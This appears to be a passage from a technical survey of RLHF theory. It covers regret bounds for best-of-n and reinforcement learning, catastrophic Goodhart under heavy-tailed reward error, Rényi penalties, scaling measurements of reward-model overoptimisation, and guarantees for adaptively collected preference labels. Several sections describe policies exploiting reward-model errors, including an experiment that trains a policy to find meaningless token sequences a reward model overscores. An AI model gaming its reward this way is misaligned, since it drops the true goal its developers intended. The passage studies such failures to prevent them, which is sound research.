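Best-of-n is safer against very rare errors because it never makes a response more than n times as likely. It would need about 51,000 draws to return the one-in-a-million output 5% of the time. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and could reach the same rate at a KL divergence of 0.49.

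### Low error with high regret

The bounds so far limit the damage an error can do, but a small mean squared error can also leave large regret that no algorithm can avoid. Suppose the reference policy gives response A once in 10,000 times. The learned reward is 0.5 for every response. This is correct except for A, whose true reward is either 0 or 1, so the root mean square error is 0.005 in both cases. A policy that gives A with probability q has regret 0.5(1 − q) if A's true reward is 1 and 0.5q if it is 0. For any q, the regret is at least 0.25 in one of the two cases.

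Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version. They consider any algorithm that can sample from the reference policy and query the learned reward. For every such algorithm there is a problem on which its regret is at least

(1/4) · √(C · ε²),

where C is at least 16 and limits the value of 1 + χ² for the good policy that serves as the comparison. With C = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the regret is at least 0.25.

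Best-of-n can match this limit when n is well chosen and the good policy never makes any response much more likely than the reference policy does. It provably gets worse when n is too large. Huang and colleagues propose a rejection-sampling method that penalises the chi-squared divergence, and they prove that it attains the best possible regret without deteriorating as n grows. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while their method's accuracy did not fall.

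### Heavy tails defeat a KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target reward and any KL budget, however small, some policy exceeds the target within the budget.

The construction picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of scoring above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the mean reward, because the extra responses all score above t. The KL cost is roughly

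(c/t) · ln(1/P(score > t)).

When the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the penalty shrinks to zero as t increases. The table gives the penalty for adding about 5 to the mean.

| Tail P(score > t) | KL cost at t = 1,000 | KL cost at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t² | 0.038 | 0.00007 |
| exp(−√t) | 0.13 | 0.005 |
| exp(−t) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Standard normal | 2,500 | 2,500,000 |

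The result also applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text. Any reweighting of finished texts corresponds to some set of next-token probabilities, so a language model could implement it.

If people's true utility has light tails, it changes very little when the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is near zero. The learned reward can then be arbitrarily high while the true utility stays at the reference policy's level. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Raising the penalty weight τ doesn't help, because the penalised objective has no maximum for any τ.

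### When light tails are enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result for a learned reward V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true utility grows without limit as τ falls to zero. This policy weights each response by exp((V + X)/τ), which equals exp(V/τ) times exp(X/τ). If these exponentials have finite means, independence ensures that the error has no effect on the distribution of V under this policy.

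They find the same split for a simpler kind of optimisation, which keeps only responses that score above a threshold. For independent errors with tails thinner than any exponential, the mean utility grows without limit as the threshold rises. It instead falls back to the reference level if the error is subexponential in the heavy-tailed sense and V has a sufficiently lighter tail.

Independence between error and utility is a strong condition, and an error that averages zero at every level of utility is not an adequate substitute. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, utility V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from responses in that range with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting mean utility as 0, but it is 1, because responses near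 the top of the range need the smallest error to reach a given high score. With either limit, more optimisation eventually stops increasing mean utility.

### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B, to see which case applies in practice.

- **Random text.** They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The Pythia scores looked approximately normal. The Starling scores had heavier tails than a normal distribution, and the diagnostics could not settle whether those tails were light or heavy.
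- **Generated text.** They used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal, with a longer tail on the low side.
- **Adversarial search.** They ran an optimiser for 1,000 iterations to find sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, but Llama would almost never write it. Using it 1% of the time would raise the mean reward by less than 0.03, at a KL cost of about 13 nats.

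These results suggest light tails on ordinary text, but the samples are too small to rule out rare errors. A sample of 16,000 responses has a 98% chance of missing a one-in-a-million output, and a 95% chance of seeing it would require about 3 million responses.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They could not search all of the 10²⁰⁰⁰-plus possible sequences. They measured the tail of the reward, which suggests but doesn't prove that the error has a similar tail. A model with a finite context has finitely many inputs, so its scores are bounded and can only approximate a heavy tail. Their theorem shows that bad policies with low KL divergence exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. They also think errors and true utility are probably dependent in practice, which would undermine the positive result even if the tails are light.

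Bounding the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart but can introduce a different error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If its developers clip the reward, training no longer accounts for the full size of the largest gains and losses.

### Rényi constraints

Zhang and colleagues, whose chaining bound for sub-Weibull processes came up earlier, propose limiting the Rényi divergence instead of the KL divergence. Sub-Weibull errors have finite moments of every order, so Hölder's inequality gives a finite bound on the policy's mean error when the Rényi divergence of any order α above 1 is limited. In the opening example, the harmful policy has a KL divergence of 0.49 but an order-2 Rényi divergence of about 7.8. Limiting the order-2 divergence to 0.49 would let the policy produce the bad output only 0.08% of the time, for a mean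 error of 0.08.

The optimal policy also changes. Instead of using the exponential weights of a KL constraint, it multiplies the reference probability of each response by

max(r − t, 0)^(1/(α−1)),

where the budget determines the threshold t. With α = 2, the weight grows only linearly above the threshold, and responses below it get probability zero.

For a reward with sub-Weibull order θ, Zhang and colleagues bound the rise in mean reward by a constant times (D_α + constant)^(1/θ), plus another constant. This bound grows much more slowly in D_α than the exponential in Hölder's bound. However, it does not shrink to zero as the policy approaches the reference policy, so it is of little use when the policy has moved only slightly from it.

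For best-of-n, the Rényi divergence is at most

ln(n^α/(α(n − 1) + 1))/(α − 1),

and the reward rises by at most the order of (ln n)^(1/θ). With θ = 1/2 and n = 1,000, that is about 48 units of scale before constants. Best-of-n therefore avoids catastrophic Goodhart at any fixed n, even when the reward is heavy-tailed.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with a language model of 1.5 billion parameters. They trained a small reward model on HH-RLHF and used a stronger one, with 1.7 billion parameters, only for evaluation. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each training reward to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept the reward's original sign. With a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561, but the ranking stays the same. They trained the policy for up to 1,500 steps with Rényi orders from 1 (the KL divergence) to 10, and evaluated it on 128 held-out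 prompts every 10 steps.

With the KL penalty and transformed rewards, the training reward kept rising while the evaluation reward rose and then collapsed. With orders of 2 and above, the evaluation reward typically rose and levelled off. Adding heavy-tailed noise to the rewards instead of transforming them gave the same pattern.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to exploit a target reward model with 8 billion parameters by finding token sequences, often meaningless, that received too high a score. They used 5,000 prompts with eight responses each and checked the results with an independent reward model. Under the KL penalty, the target score kept rising while the independent score eventually fell. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, the two scores rose together and then flattened, and the upper tail of the target score was lighter, especially at order 4.

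Both experiments used a penalty weight of 1 for every order α. Since the Rényi divergence never decreases as α grows, a higher order also gives a stricter penalty at the same weight. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the penalty's strength rather than its order. A comparison with a KL penalty at its best-tuned weight would separate the two effects.

### Measurements of overoptimisation

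In the 2022 experiments with a large reward model in place of annotators, Gao and colleagues also measured what happens to a policy trained on the fitted rewards. The large "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and the fitted models had between 3 million and 3 billion. With d = √KL, these formulas described the gold score R:

- best-of-n: R = d(c₁ − c₂ · d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(c₁ − c₂ · ln d)

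The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the method and the reward model. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, and for best-of-n the peak is at d = c₁/(2c₂). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

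Independent normal errors cannot explain the fall. If the learned reward is the gold reward plus independent normal noise, the expected gold gain is a fixed fraction of the learned gain:

Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the noise variance is a quarter of the gold variance, 80% of any gain in the learned reward is also a gain in the gold reward, however far the policy is optimised. The gold reward can fall only if the errors are heavy-tailed or depend on it. Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the more likely cause, because the reward models they tested appeared light-tailed.

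Gao and colleagues also guessed that two reward models with the same validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their sizes, but they found only weak evidence for this. A low loss on held-out comparisons may therefore help to choose between similar models, but it does not show how far a policy can safely move from its starting point.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train no separate reward model. The formula that describes overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods when quality is measured by win rates judged by GPT-4.

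*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* measures how the peak gold reward depends on the number of comparisons, M. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the fitted models had between 0.6 and 4 billion. The experiment increased M from 600 to 300,000 and evaluated best-of-n on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. The peak gold reward grew roughly like √(ln M). For the smallest model, this form explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Growth was clearly very slow, but the fits for that model barely distinguish √(ln M) from ln M.

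The paper derives this form from a simple model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. A share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. No policy within a KL budget K can then gain more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with K repeats the sub-Gaussian bound. The other part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about the rest. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected maximum of about 2pM normal variables. With p = 1 and 100,000 comparisons, this limit is 4.9σ, and increasing the KL budget beyond about 12 nats cannot raise it. Collecting 100 times as many comparisons raises it by only 17%.

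This model assumes that a comparison reveals nothing about similar responses, whereas a reward model is useful mainly because it generalises. Still, experiments with real networks showed the same slow growth. The excess risk may fall as fast as 1/M, but the reward a policy can gain from the extra data rises far more slowly.

### When the prompts change too

After deployment, the prompts may also differ from those in the preference data. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the resulting error for rewards between 0 and 1. They compare a policy's measured objective, including the KL penalty, with its true value, and split the difference into three parts:

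- *Sampling error* comes from evaluating the policy on finitely many prompts and responses.
- *Reward shift error* is at most √(1 + χ²) · ε, where χ² now compares the joint distribution of prompts and responses in deployment with the one in the preference data.
- *Clipping error* arises because developers often cap extreme values of ln w when they estimate the KL penalty. It equals at most the penalty weight times the average amount that the cap removes.

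The sampling error is easy to reduce. With 10,000 prompts, four responses to each, a penalty weight of 0.1 and a cap of 10, it is at most 0.067 at 95% confidence. More evaluation data do not reduce the other two parts.

Tang and colleagues also show that √(1 + χ²) is at most a prompt factor times a policy factor, where the policy factor is taken at the worst prompt. No reward can be off by more than 1, so if ε is 0.1, the bound becomes useless once this product reaches 10. With best-of-n, the product reaches 10 at n = 200 if the prompts stay the same, and at n = 50 if the prompt factor is 2.

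The bound also depends on ε, the error in the rewards themselves, which preference labels do not measure directly. Estimating ε from excess risk brings back the exponential factor for large reward differences. Developers can reduce the policy factor by collecting comparisons of responses that the current policy produces, but those comparisons depend on the labels used to train that policy.

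## Which steps of the proof fail when labels are collected adaptively?

Suppose an item wins each comparison with probability 1/2, and annotators compare it a second time only if it won the first. Half the time it loses the first comparison, and its observed win rate is 0. A quarter of the time it wins twice, for a rate of 1, and a quarter of the time it wins once and loses once, for a rate of 1/2. The observed win rate averages 0.375, below the true rate of 0.5, because a first loss ends the data collection, while a first win can be offset by a loss in the second comparison.

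The sum of the label errors has mean zero, even though the win rate is biased. A label's error is 1/2 for a win and −1/2 for a loss, so the sums in the three cases are −1/2, 1 and 0. Their probability-weighted mean is −1/4 + 1/4 + 0 = 0. This holds because each new error has mean zero given everything that came before it, which makes the running total a *martingale*. The win rate is biased because it divides by the number of labels, which depends on the labels themselves.

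When labels are collected adaptively, the chaining proof fails at the steps that treat the sample as representative of one fixed distribution. The steps that add up errors still work, with some changes.

### Replacing independence with conditional expectations

The theorem of Balázs and colleagues needs independence only to pass from one draw to the average under conditions C4 and C5. For adaptive data, C5 needs a conditional form. Let L_t(f) be the expected value of the loss difference D_t(f, f*) at round t given all earlier inputs and labels, and assume that

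E[exp((r · L_t(f) − D_t(f, f*))/θ) | history] ≤ 1

for every possible history. Multiply these factors over all n rounds and take the expectation over the last round first. Its factor has a conditional mean of at most 1, so removing it cannot lower the mean of the product. Removing the other factors in the same way, from last to first, shows that the whole product has a mean of at most 1, just as it does for independent data. For a class of N functions that contains f*, Markov's inequality and the union bound then give, with probability at least 1 − κ,

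(1/n) Σ L_t(f_n) ≤ θ ln(N/κ)/(rn),

where f_n is the function that ERM picks.

Standard inequalities do the same for C4. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality as the martingale version of Hoeffding's, and Freedman's inequality as the martingale version of Bernstein's, where the sum of the conditional variances replaces the total variance. The proofs barely change. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) points out that the deviation inequality still applies even if the mechanism that generates the data learns during an experiment.

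The table goes through the main steps.

| Step | With adaptive labels |
|---|---|
| Passing from C5 to the sample average | Works if C5 holds given every history |
| Passing from C4 to the sample average | Works if the tail bound holds given every history |
| Treating L_n(f) as an estimate of L(f) | Estimates the average of L_t(f) over the inputs visited |
| Comparing with a fixed best function f* | Works if the model is correct; otherwise f* depends on the inputs |
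| Leaving out functions with low excess risk, and re-centring each ball | Fails, because the choice of functions depends on the labels |
| Centring features with sample means, or building covers from the sample | Fails without a new argument |
| Applying the bound to new comparisons | Fails unless the visited inputs cover the new ones |

### When the model is wrong

If the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the class contains the true reward difference, that function has the lowest expected loss on every input, so it remains the best function whichever inputs the collector chooses. If the model is wrong, the best function trades error on some inputs against error on others, so which function is best depends on the mix of inputs.

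Suppose a reward model uses only length, and annotators prefer the longer response 90% of the time on advice prompts and 50% of the time on factual prompts. With equal numbers of both, the model's best prediction is that annotators prefer the longer response 70% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.85. If early labels lead the collector to ask about advice 90% of the time, the best prediction rises to 86%, a difference of 1.8. The best reward function is now random because it depends on the mix of prompts, which depends on the early labels.

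Fixing f* in advance does not solve the problem. If the benchmark is 0.85 and f predicts the correct 90% for advice prompts, then f beats the benchmark on those prompts, with L_t(f) = −0.116. By Jensen's inequality, the mean in C5 is then at least exp(0.116(1 − r)/θ), which is above 1 for every θ and every r below 1. The condition behind the fast rate therefore fails once the collector reaches a history after which it asks only about advice.

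### Localisation and covers

The proof sets aside functions with very low excess risk and re-centres each ball of the cover on its best function. Both steps are forms of *localisation*, and with independent data they depend only on the fixed distribution. With adaptive data, the average of L_t(f) depends on the labels, so these choices do too. The union bound then fails, because it needs a list of functions fixed before the labels arrive.

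Linear rewards with bounded features and weights avoid this difficulty. A fixed cover of the weights works for every history, because nearby weight vectors give similar rewards on every possible input. If the model is correct, the logistic loss also satisfies the Bernstein condition on every input, with the same exponential constant as before. The sharper results of Chardon and colleagues are harder to carry over because they depend on the share of close calls in the data, which an adaptive collector might change by seeking out close calls or no longer asking about them.

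Another way to keep the original proof is to collect labels in batches and change the collection rule only between batches, so that the draws within a batch are independent given the past. Bibaut, Chambaz and colleagues (2021) mention an algorithm of this kind, with geometrically growing batches, in *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data*. If each batch is twice as large as the one before, the last batch holds about half of all labels, and the original theorem applies to it. The resulting bound covers only new draws from that batch's rule.

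### The Hellinger bound for visited inputs

The Hellinger bound for a correct model and a class of N functions has a martingale version with the same constant.

Let h_t²(f) be the squared Hellinger distance between the predicted and true preference probabilities for the pair that annotators labelled at round t. Given that pair and the history, the square root of p_f(y_t)/p*(y_t) has mean 1 − h_t²(f), however the collector chose the pair. Dividing by this mean gives a factor with conditional mean 1, so the product

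M_n(f) = Π √(p_f(y_t)/p*(y_t)) / (1 − h_t²(f))

also has mean 1. By Markov's inequality and the union bound, with probability at least 1 − κ, M_n(f) is below N/κ for every f in the class. Taking logarithms and using −ln(1 − h²) ≥ h² gives

Σ h_t²(f) ≤ ln(N/κ) + (1/2) Σ D_t(f, f*).

The last sum is at most zero for the function that ERM picks, so

(1/n) Σ h_t²(f_n) ≤ ln(N/κ)/n.

With a million functions, 100,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, the root mean square error in preference probabilities is at most 0.018 on the pairs visited, the same as for independent data. Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to a whole sequence of such products, makes the bound hold simultaneously after every label, so developers can refit the model and stop collecting labels whenever they like.

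The bound covers only past inputs. In this example, the squared distances sum to at most 16.8 over all 100,000 pairs. If annotators saw one kind of pair only ten times, the squared distances on those pairs could sum to at most 10, so the bound allows any error on them. With independent draws this does little harm, because a kind of pair that was rare in the past will also be rare in the future. But an adaptive collector may have dropped a good response after one unlucky loss, and a later policy may produce that response often.

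Random exploration closes part of the gap. Suppose that in every round the collector draws the pair from a fixed distribution μ with probability at least ε. Conditioning on the history before the draw, and repeating the argument, gives

h_μ²(f_n) ≤ ln(N/κ)/(εn),

where h_μ² is the mean squared Hellinger distance on new draws from μ. With ε = 0.1, the root mean square error in the example is at most 0.058. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) has a general inequality between realised sums and sums of conditional means that would also connect past and future draws, but here its limit would be about ten times as large.

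### Sequential complexity

An infinite class needs a cover, and an ordinary cover can fail because the collector may choose inputs where functions differ in ways the cover ignores. Consider functions that equal 1 when a feature exceeds some threshold and 0 otherwise, and suppose the labels are pure coin flips. The collector first asks for a label at the middle of the range. If the label is positive, any threshold below that point fits it, so the collector next asks about the middle of the lower half. If the label is negative, the collector asks about the middle of the upper half. It keeps halving the remaining interval in this way, and after n labels some threshold fits all n coin flips. With a large sample of independent draws, every threshold would fit the labels little better than chance.

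*On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes* (2020) describes the contrast using two dimensions. The VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way, is 1 for thresholds. The Littlestone dimension, the same count when each input may depend on the earlier labels, is infinite for thresholds. The search can continue indefinitely only if the feature has unlimited precision. If the feature has about a million distinct values, the search ends after 20 labels.

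Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2013), in *Sequential Complexities and Uniform Martingale Laws of Large Numbers*, work out which classes are safe from this kind of search. They place inputs on a binary tree of depth n and flip a fair coin, ε_t = ±1, at each node to decide which branch to follow. The tree describes one way in which the next input can depend on the past. The *sequential Rademacher complexity* is

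R_n(F) = sup E[sup (1/n) Σ ε_t f(z_t(ε_1, …, ε_(t−1)))],

with the outer supremum over trees and the inner one over functions. It measures how well the class can fit coin flips when inputs may depend on earlier flips. For any way of collecting data, the expected largest gap between average conditional means and sample averages is at most 2R_n(F). A lower bound shows that, in the worst case, the gap really is of this order.

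Chaining then works much as before, but with a different kind of cover. A *sequential cover* is a set of trees labelled with numbers. For every function and every path there must be a tree in the set that stays close to the function along that path, and different paths may use different trees. Rakhlin and colleagues illustrate the saving with 2^(n−1) functions, each of which is zero everywhere except at one leaf. Two trees cover all of them, one that is zero everywhere and one that equals 1 at the leaves. For functions with values between −1 and 1,

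R_n(F) ≤ inf over α of [4α + (12/√n) · ∫ √(ln N(δ)) dδ],

where N(δ) is the sequential covering number and the integral runs from α to 1.

Any cover that is accurate on every possible input is also a sequential cover, so the entropy of bounded linear rewards stays at about d ln(3/δ) and adaptive collection does not change the rate. The constants are still a problem, because with 100 features and 100,000 comparisons the bound on the gap is about 1.1, and the gap can never exceed 2.

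*Majorizing Measures, Sequential Complexities, and Online Learning* (Block, Dagan and Rakhlin, 2021) extends generic chaining to this setting. Its high-probability bound removes an extra factor that grew with a power of ln n and has the same form as the bound for independent data. The result assumes functions with values between 0 and 1, so it does not cover unbounded rewards, and like the earlier bound it gives the slow rate.

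Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*, use sequential complexities for a different purpose, to determine when some learner can predict nearly as well as the best function in a class, even if an adversary chooses the inputs and labels. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *Sequential Probability Assignment with Binary Alphabets and Large Classes of Experts*, study binary outcomes under the logarithmic loss, whose slope in the predicted probability is unbounded. These results do not automatically apply to ERM, because other methods can learn some classes in this sense that ERM cannot.

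### Weighting the losses

Importance weighting restores a fixed target. Bibaut and colleagues assume that contexts are independent draws from one distribution, that the collector chooses an action by a rule g_t that may depend on the past, and that outcomes depend only on the context and the action. For preference data, the context would be a prompt and the action a pair of responses. Their method minimises

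(1/n) Σ (g*(a_t | x_t)/g_t(a_t | x_t)) · loss(f, t),

where g* is a reference rule that developers choose. The weighted loss has the same conditional mean in every round, namely the risk of f under g*. The best function is fixed again, even if the model is wrong.

Weighting the loss increases its variance. If no weight exceeds γ, the mean square of a weighted loss is at most γ times that of the unweighted loss under g*, so the slow-rate error is of order √(γ/n). A general chaining bound for martingales can give a worse dependence on γ, because it treats the weighted loss as an arbitrary function. Bibaut and colleagues avoid this by covering the unweighted functions. At the end of the chain they need only the mean of the remaining error, in which the weight cancels the sampling probability exactly. They assume a bounded loss and an entropy of order ε^(−p), and the slow rate above requires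 p < 2. For least squares over a convex class, also with p < 2, they obtain the faster rate (γ/n)^(1/(1+p/2)).

In practice γ grows as the collector explores less. Zhan, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Learning with Adaptively Collected Data*, show how much this must cost when the goal is to choose a policy. If each action has probability at least g_t in round t, then for any learning method there is a problem on which the expected regret is at least of order

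√(dimension of the policy class / Σ g_t).

If the exploration rate g_t falls faster than 1/t, its sum stays finite and the regret need not vanish, however many labels are collected. For g_t = t^(−β), the lower bound is of order n^(−(1−β)/2), ignoring the dimension. An early version of the paper by Zhan, Ren and colleagues had an upper bound that shrank more slowly, at n^(−(1/2−β)). Bibaut and colleagues matched the lower bound's rate with plain importance weighting, and the current version of the Zhan and Ren paper also matches it. The table shows these rates for n = 100,000, without constants.

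| β | Exploration in the last round | Earlier upper bound | Best possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constant | 0.0032 | 0.0032 |
| 1/4 | 5.6% | 0.056 | 0.013 |
| 1/3 | 2.2% | 0.15 | 0.022 |
| 1/2 | 0.3% | 1 | 0.056 |

The proof by Zhan, Ren and colleagues uses tree-based chaining. The bounds for trees require bounded terms, but dividing by a probability that approaches zero makes the terms unbounded. The proof therefore first shows that the sum of squared terms is well behaved with high probability, then chains over the policy class on that event.

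Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, prove a bound for classes whose entropy grows like v · ln(1/ε), as it does for linear functions with v features. With exploration of at least t^(−β), outcomes and functions bounded by 1, and finitely many actions, the largest deviation is at most of order

n^((β−1)/2) · (√v + √x) + n^(β−1) · (v ln n + x) · ln n,

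except with probability of order exp(−x) + exp(−cn^(1−β)). They fix all the contexts first, so that only the choices and outcomes remain random, and chain with Freedman's inequality. The second term matters at realistic sizes. With v = 100, β = 1/3 and 100,000 observations, the first term is about 0.2 and the second about 6, before constants. With constant exploration they are 0.03 and 0.13.

Bibaut and colleagues also compared weighted and unweighted fitting on 51 classification datasets, which they turned into adaptive decision problems. On each dataset, a collector made 100,000 choices, exploring with probability t^(−1/3) at step t. The researchers then measured the fitted models' squared error under uniformly random choices. Importance weighting clearly improved linear models but made little difference for decision trees, which are flexible enough to fit the true function more closely.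 This is what one would expect if adaptive collection harms unweighted fitting mainly when the model is wrong.

Weights are harder to use for text. If the current policy makes every token of a 100-token response 10% less likely than the reference rule does, the weight for that response is 0.9^(−100), or about 38,000. For a pair of such responses it is 1.4 billion.

### The price of an adaptive design

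For linear regression there is a guarantee that covers any new input without weights. Suppose y_t = η*·x_t + noise, where the noise is standard normal, and fit the weights by ridge regression with penalty λ. Let D_n = λI + Σ x_t x_tᵀ, and for a new feature vector v let s(v) = √(vᵀ D_n⁻¹ v), roughly the standard error of the prediction. If an experimenter fixes all inputs in advance and λ is negligible, the error is at most

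s(v) · √(2 ln(2/κ))

with probability at least 1 − κ. If the inputs depend on earlier outcomes, a *self-normalised* bound by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues gives

s(v) · [√λ · |η*| + √(2 ln(1/κ) + ln(det D_n/det D_0))].

Both bounds are wide for directions that are rare in the data, so developers can see where the model is unreliable. At 95% confidence, the multiplier of s(v) is 2.7 for a fixed design and 27 for an adaptive one, given 100 equally common features of length 1, 100,000 observations, λ = 1 and weights of length 1.

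Lattimore's *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates* shows that most of this difference is real. In his construction, either all weights are zero, or the first weight is 1 and the other d weights are random, and the statistician must work out which case holds. At each moment the collector uses the current estimate of the other weights to set the first feature so that the predicted outcome is zero in both cases. The data therefore never make one case more likely than the other. The best guess for the first weight is always 1/2, even though its feature has varied enough to make the standard error look small.

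Lattimore computes the best achievable mean squared error, divided by s(v)², exactly. For λ = 1 and d equally common features it is

(1 + d ln(1 + n/d) − d + d²/(d + n))/4.

For a fixed design, the same ratio is bounded by a constant. In this adaptive case it is 148 when d = 100 and n = 100,000, so a typical error is about 12 times what s(v) implies. He proves this in continuous time, and his experiments suggest that it also holds for separate observations. This is a worst case in which the collector tries to confuse the statistician, and an ordinary labelling process may increase the error much less.

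The self-normalised bound also depends on the scale of the features through λ. *Self-Normalized Martingales and Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that a bound can avoid this dependence when there is only one feature. The expected squared self-normalised error is then at most of order ln n, whatever the feature's size. With two or more features, no useful scale-free bound holds for every adaptive design. This is true even if the features are bounded, because any bad case can be rescaled into one with bounded features. A scale-free bound becomes possible again if the collector keeps its choices random enough that, whatever the history, the distribution of the next feature vector has a bounded density relative to some fixed distribution.

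### Why weak dependence is a different assumption

Time series are also dependent, and generic chaining works for many of them. *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data* (Amorino, Brownlees and Ghosh, 2026) even allows sub-Weibull data. It assumes *β-mixing*, which means that the dependence between past and future observations fades as the gap between them grows. Observations far enough apart are then nearly independent, and a coupling argument replaces them with independent copies, which adds only a small error. The bound has the usual terms in γ_2 and γ_θ for tails of order θ, but an effective sample size replaces the actual one. If dependence lasts for about 20 observations, 100,000 observations count as roughly 5,000.

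A learner's choices can depend on its early labels indefinitely, which violates the mixing assumption. Suppose a collector compares response A for the rest of the experiment if the first label favours it, and response B otherwise. The β-mixing coefficient between the first label and the choice a million rounds later is still 1/2, so the effective sample size never grows. The application to ERM also assumes a stationary series, in which every observation has the same distribution. The collector's inputs drift as it learns, so there may be no single target distribution. A collector that used only recent labels and kept exploring might satisfy both assumptions, but that would need a proof for the specific collector. The martingale results need neither assumption because they compare each observation with its own conditional mean.

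### Heavy tails together with adaptive choices

Binary labels stay bounded however the collector chooses the pairs, but with numerical feedback, adaptive choices can make the noise worse. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 100 on 1% of prompts and 1 on the rest. If prompts are drawn independently, the overall standard deviation is about 10. If the collector keeps returning to the prompts with the highest scores, it will mostly pick the noisy ones, and the standard deviation will be close to 100. The moment condition must therefore hold given every history, not only under the original distribution.

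If it does, martingale inequalities can bound the error for a single function. *Safeguarded Accelerated Adaptive Search under Unreliable Gradient Oracles* (2026), on optimisation with noisy gradients, includes versions for sub-Weibull tails and for tails with only finitely many finite moments. If moments are finite only up to order 1 + ε, with ε at most 1, the sum of n errors is of order n^(1/(1+ε)). For 100,000 labels, the average error is then about 0.003 when ε = 1 (finite variance) and 0.02 when ε = 1/2. Extending these inequalities to a whole class of functions is harder, because the sequential bounds of Rakhlin et al. and Block et al. assume bounded functions, and those of Bibaut et al. and Whitehouse et al. assume bounded losses or outcomes.

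*Linear bandits* are the setting where the combined cost is best understood. In each of T rounds a learner picks a feature vector x, receives a reward with mean η*·x plus noise, and tries to keep its total regret low. Tajdini, Scarlett and Jamieson (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, assume that the noise has a bounded moment of order 1 + ε. They prove that the best possible regret lies, up to logarithmic factors, between

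d^(2ε/(1+ε)) · T^(1/(1+ε)) and d^((1+3ε)/(2(1+ε))) · T^(1/(1+ε)).

With finite variance (ε = 1), both expressions equal d√T, the rate for light-tailed noise. Heavy tails therefore don't change the rate as long as the variance is finite and the learner uses a robust estimator. With ε = 1/2, d = 10 and T = 100,000, the regret per round is between 0.10 and 0.15, ignoring constants, compared with 0.03 for finite variance. Several earlier papers treated d · T^(1/(1+ε)) as the optimal rate. Tajdini and colleagues trace this view to a lower bound that was proved using noise with a moment that grew with d.

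Their lower bound shows why infinite variance makes learning so hard. The learner faces d separate choices between two options, one slightly better than the other, and the reward is almost always zero. With the numbers above, each round gives a reward of 100 with a probability between 0.0005 and 0.001, depending on how many choices are right. In 100,000 rounds the learner therefore sees only about 50 to 100 nonzero rewards and must work out all ten choices from them.

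## What guarantees and evidence exist for preference labels collected during training?

Policies trained with preference labels collected during training provably approach the best policy, but the proofs assume bounded rewards and usually a reward class that contains the true reward function. Earlier bounds also grow exponentially with the reward range. A learner can avoid this growth by comparing responses of similar quality. In experiments, language models improve over several rounds of labelling, while elaborate rules for choosing which responses to compare add much less.

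### Collecting labels in rounds

In each round of training, the current policy generates pairs of responses, annotators choose between them, and developers update the reward model and the policy. Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 describes collecting more than a million human comparisons in weekly batches. Meta gathered new comparisons with the latest chat model before each round of tuning, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on responses unlike those it was trained on. Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant describes updating reward models and policies about once a week with new feedback.

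Recent academic experiments are smaller. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) run three rounds and use a reward model instead of annotators.

Large rounds also simplify the analysis, because bounds for independent data apply within any round whose policy stays fixed. With three equal rounds, a slow-rate bound that uses only the last round's labels is about 1.7 times as large as it would be with all the labels.

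### How an online guarantee works

Online guarantees usually bound a learner's total regret over T rounds. If the regret is small, a policy picked at random from the T rounds is good on average.

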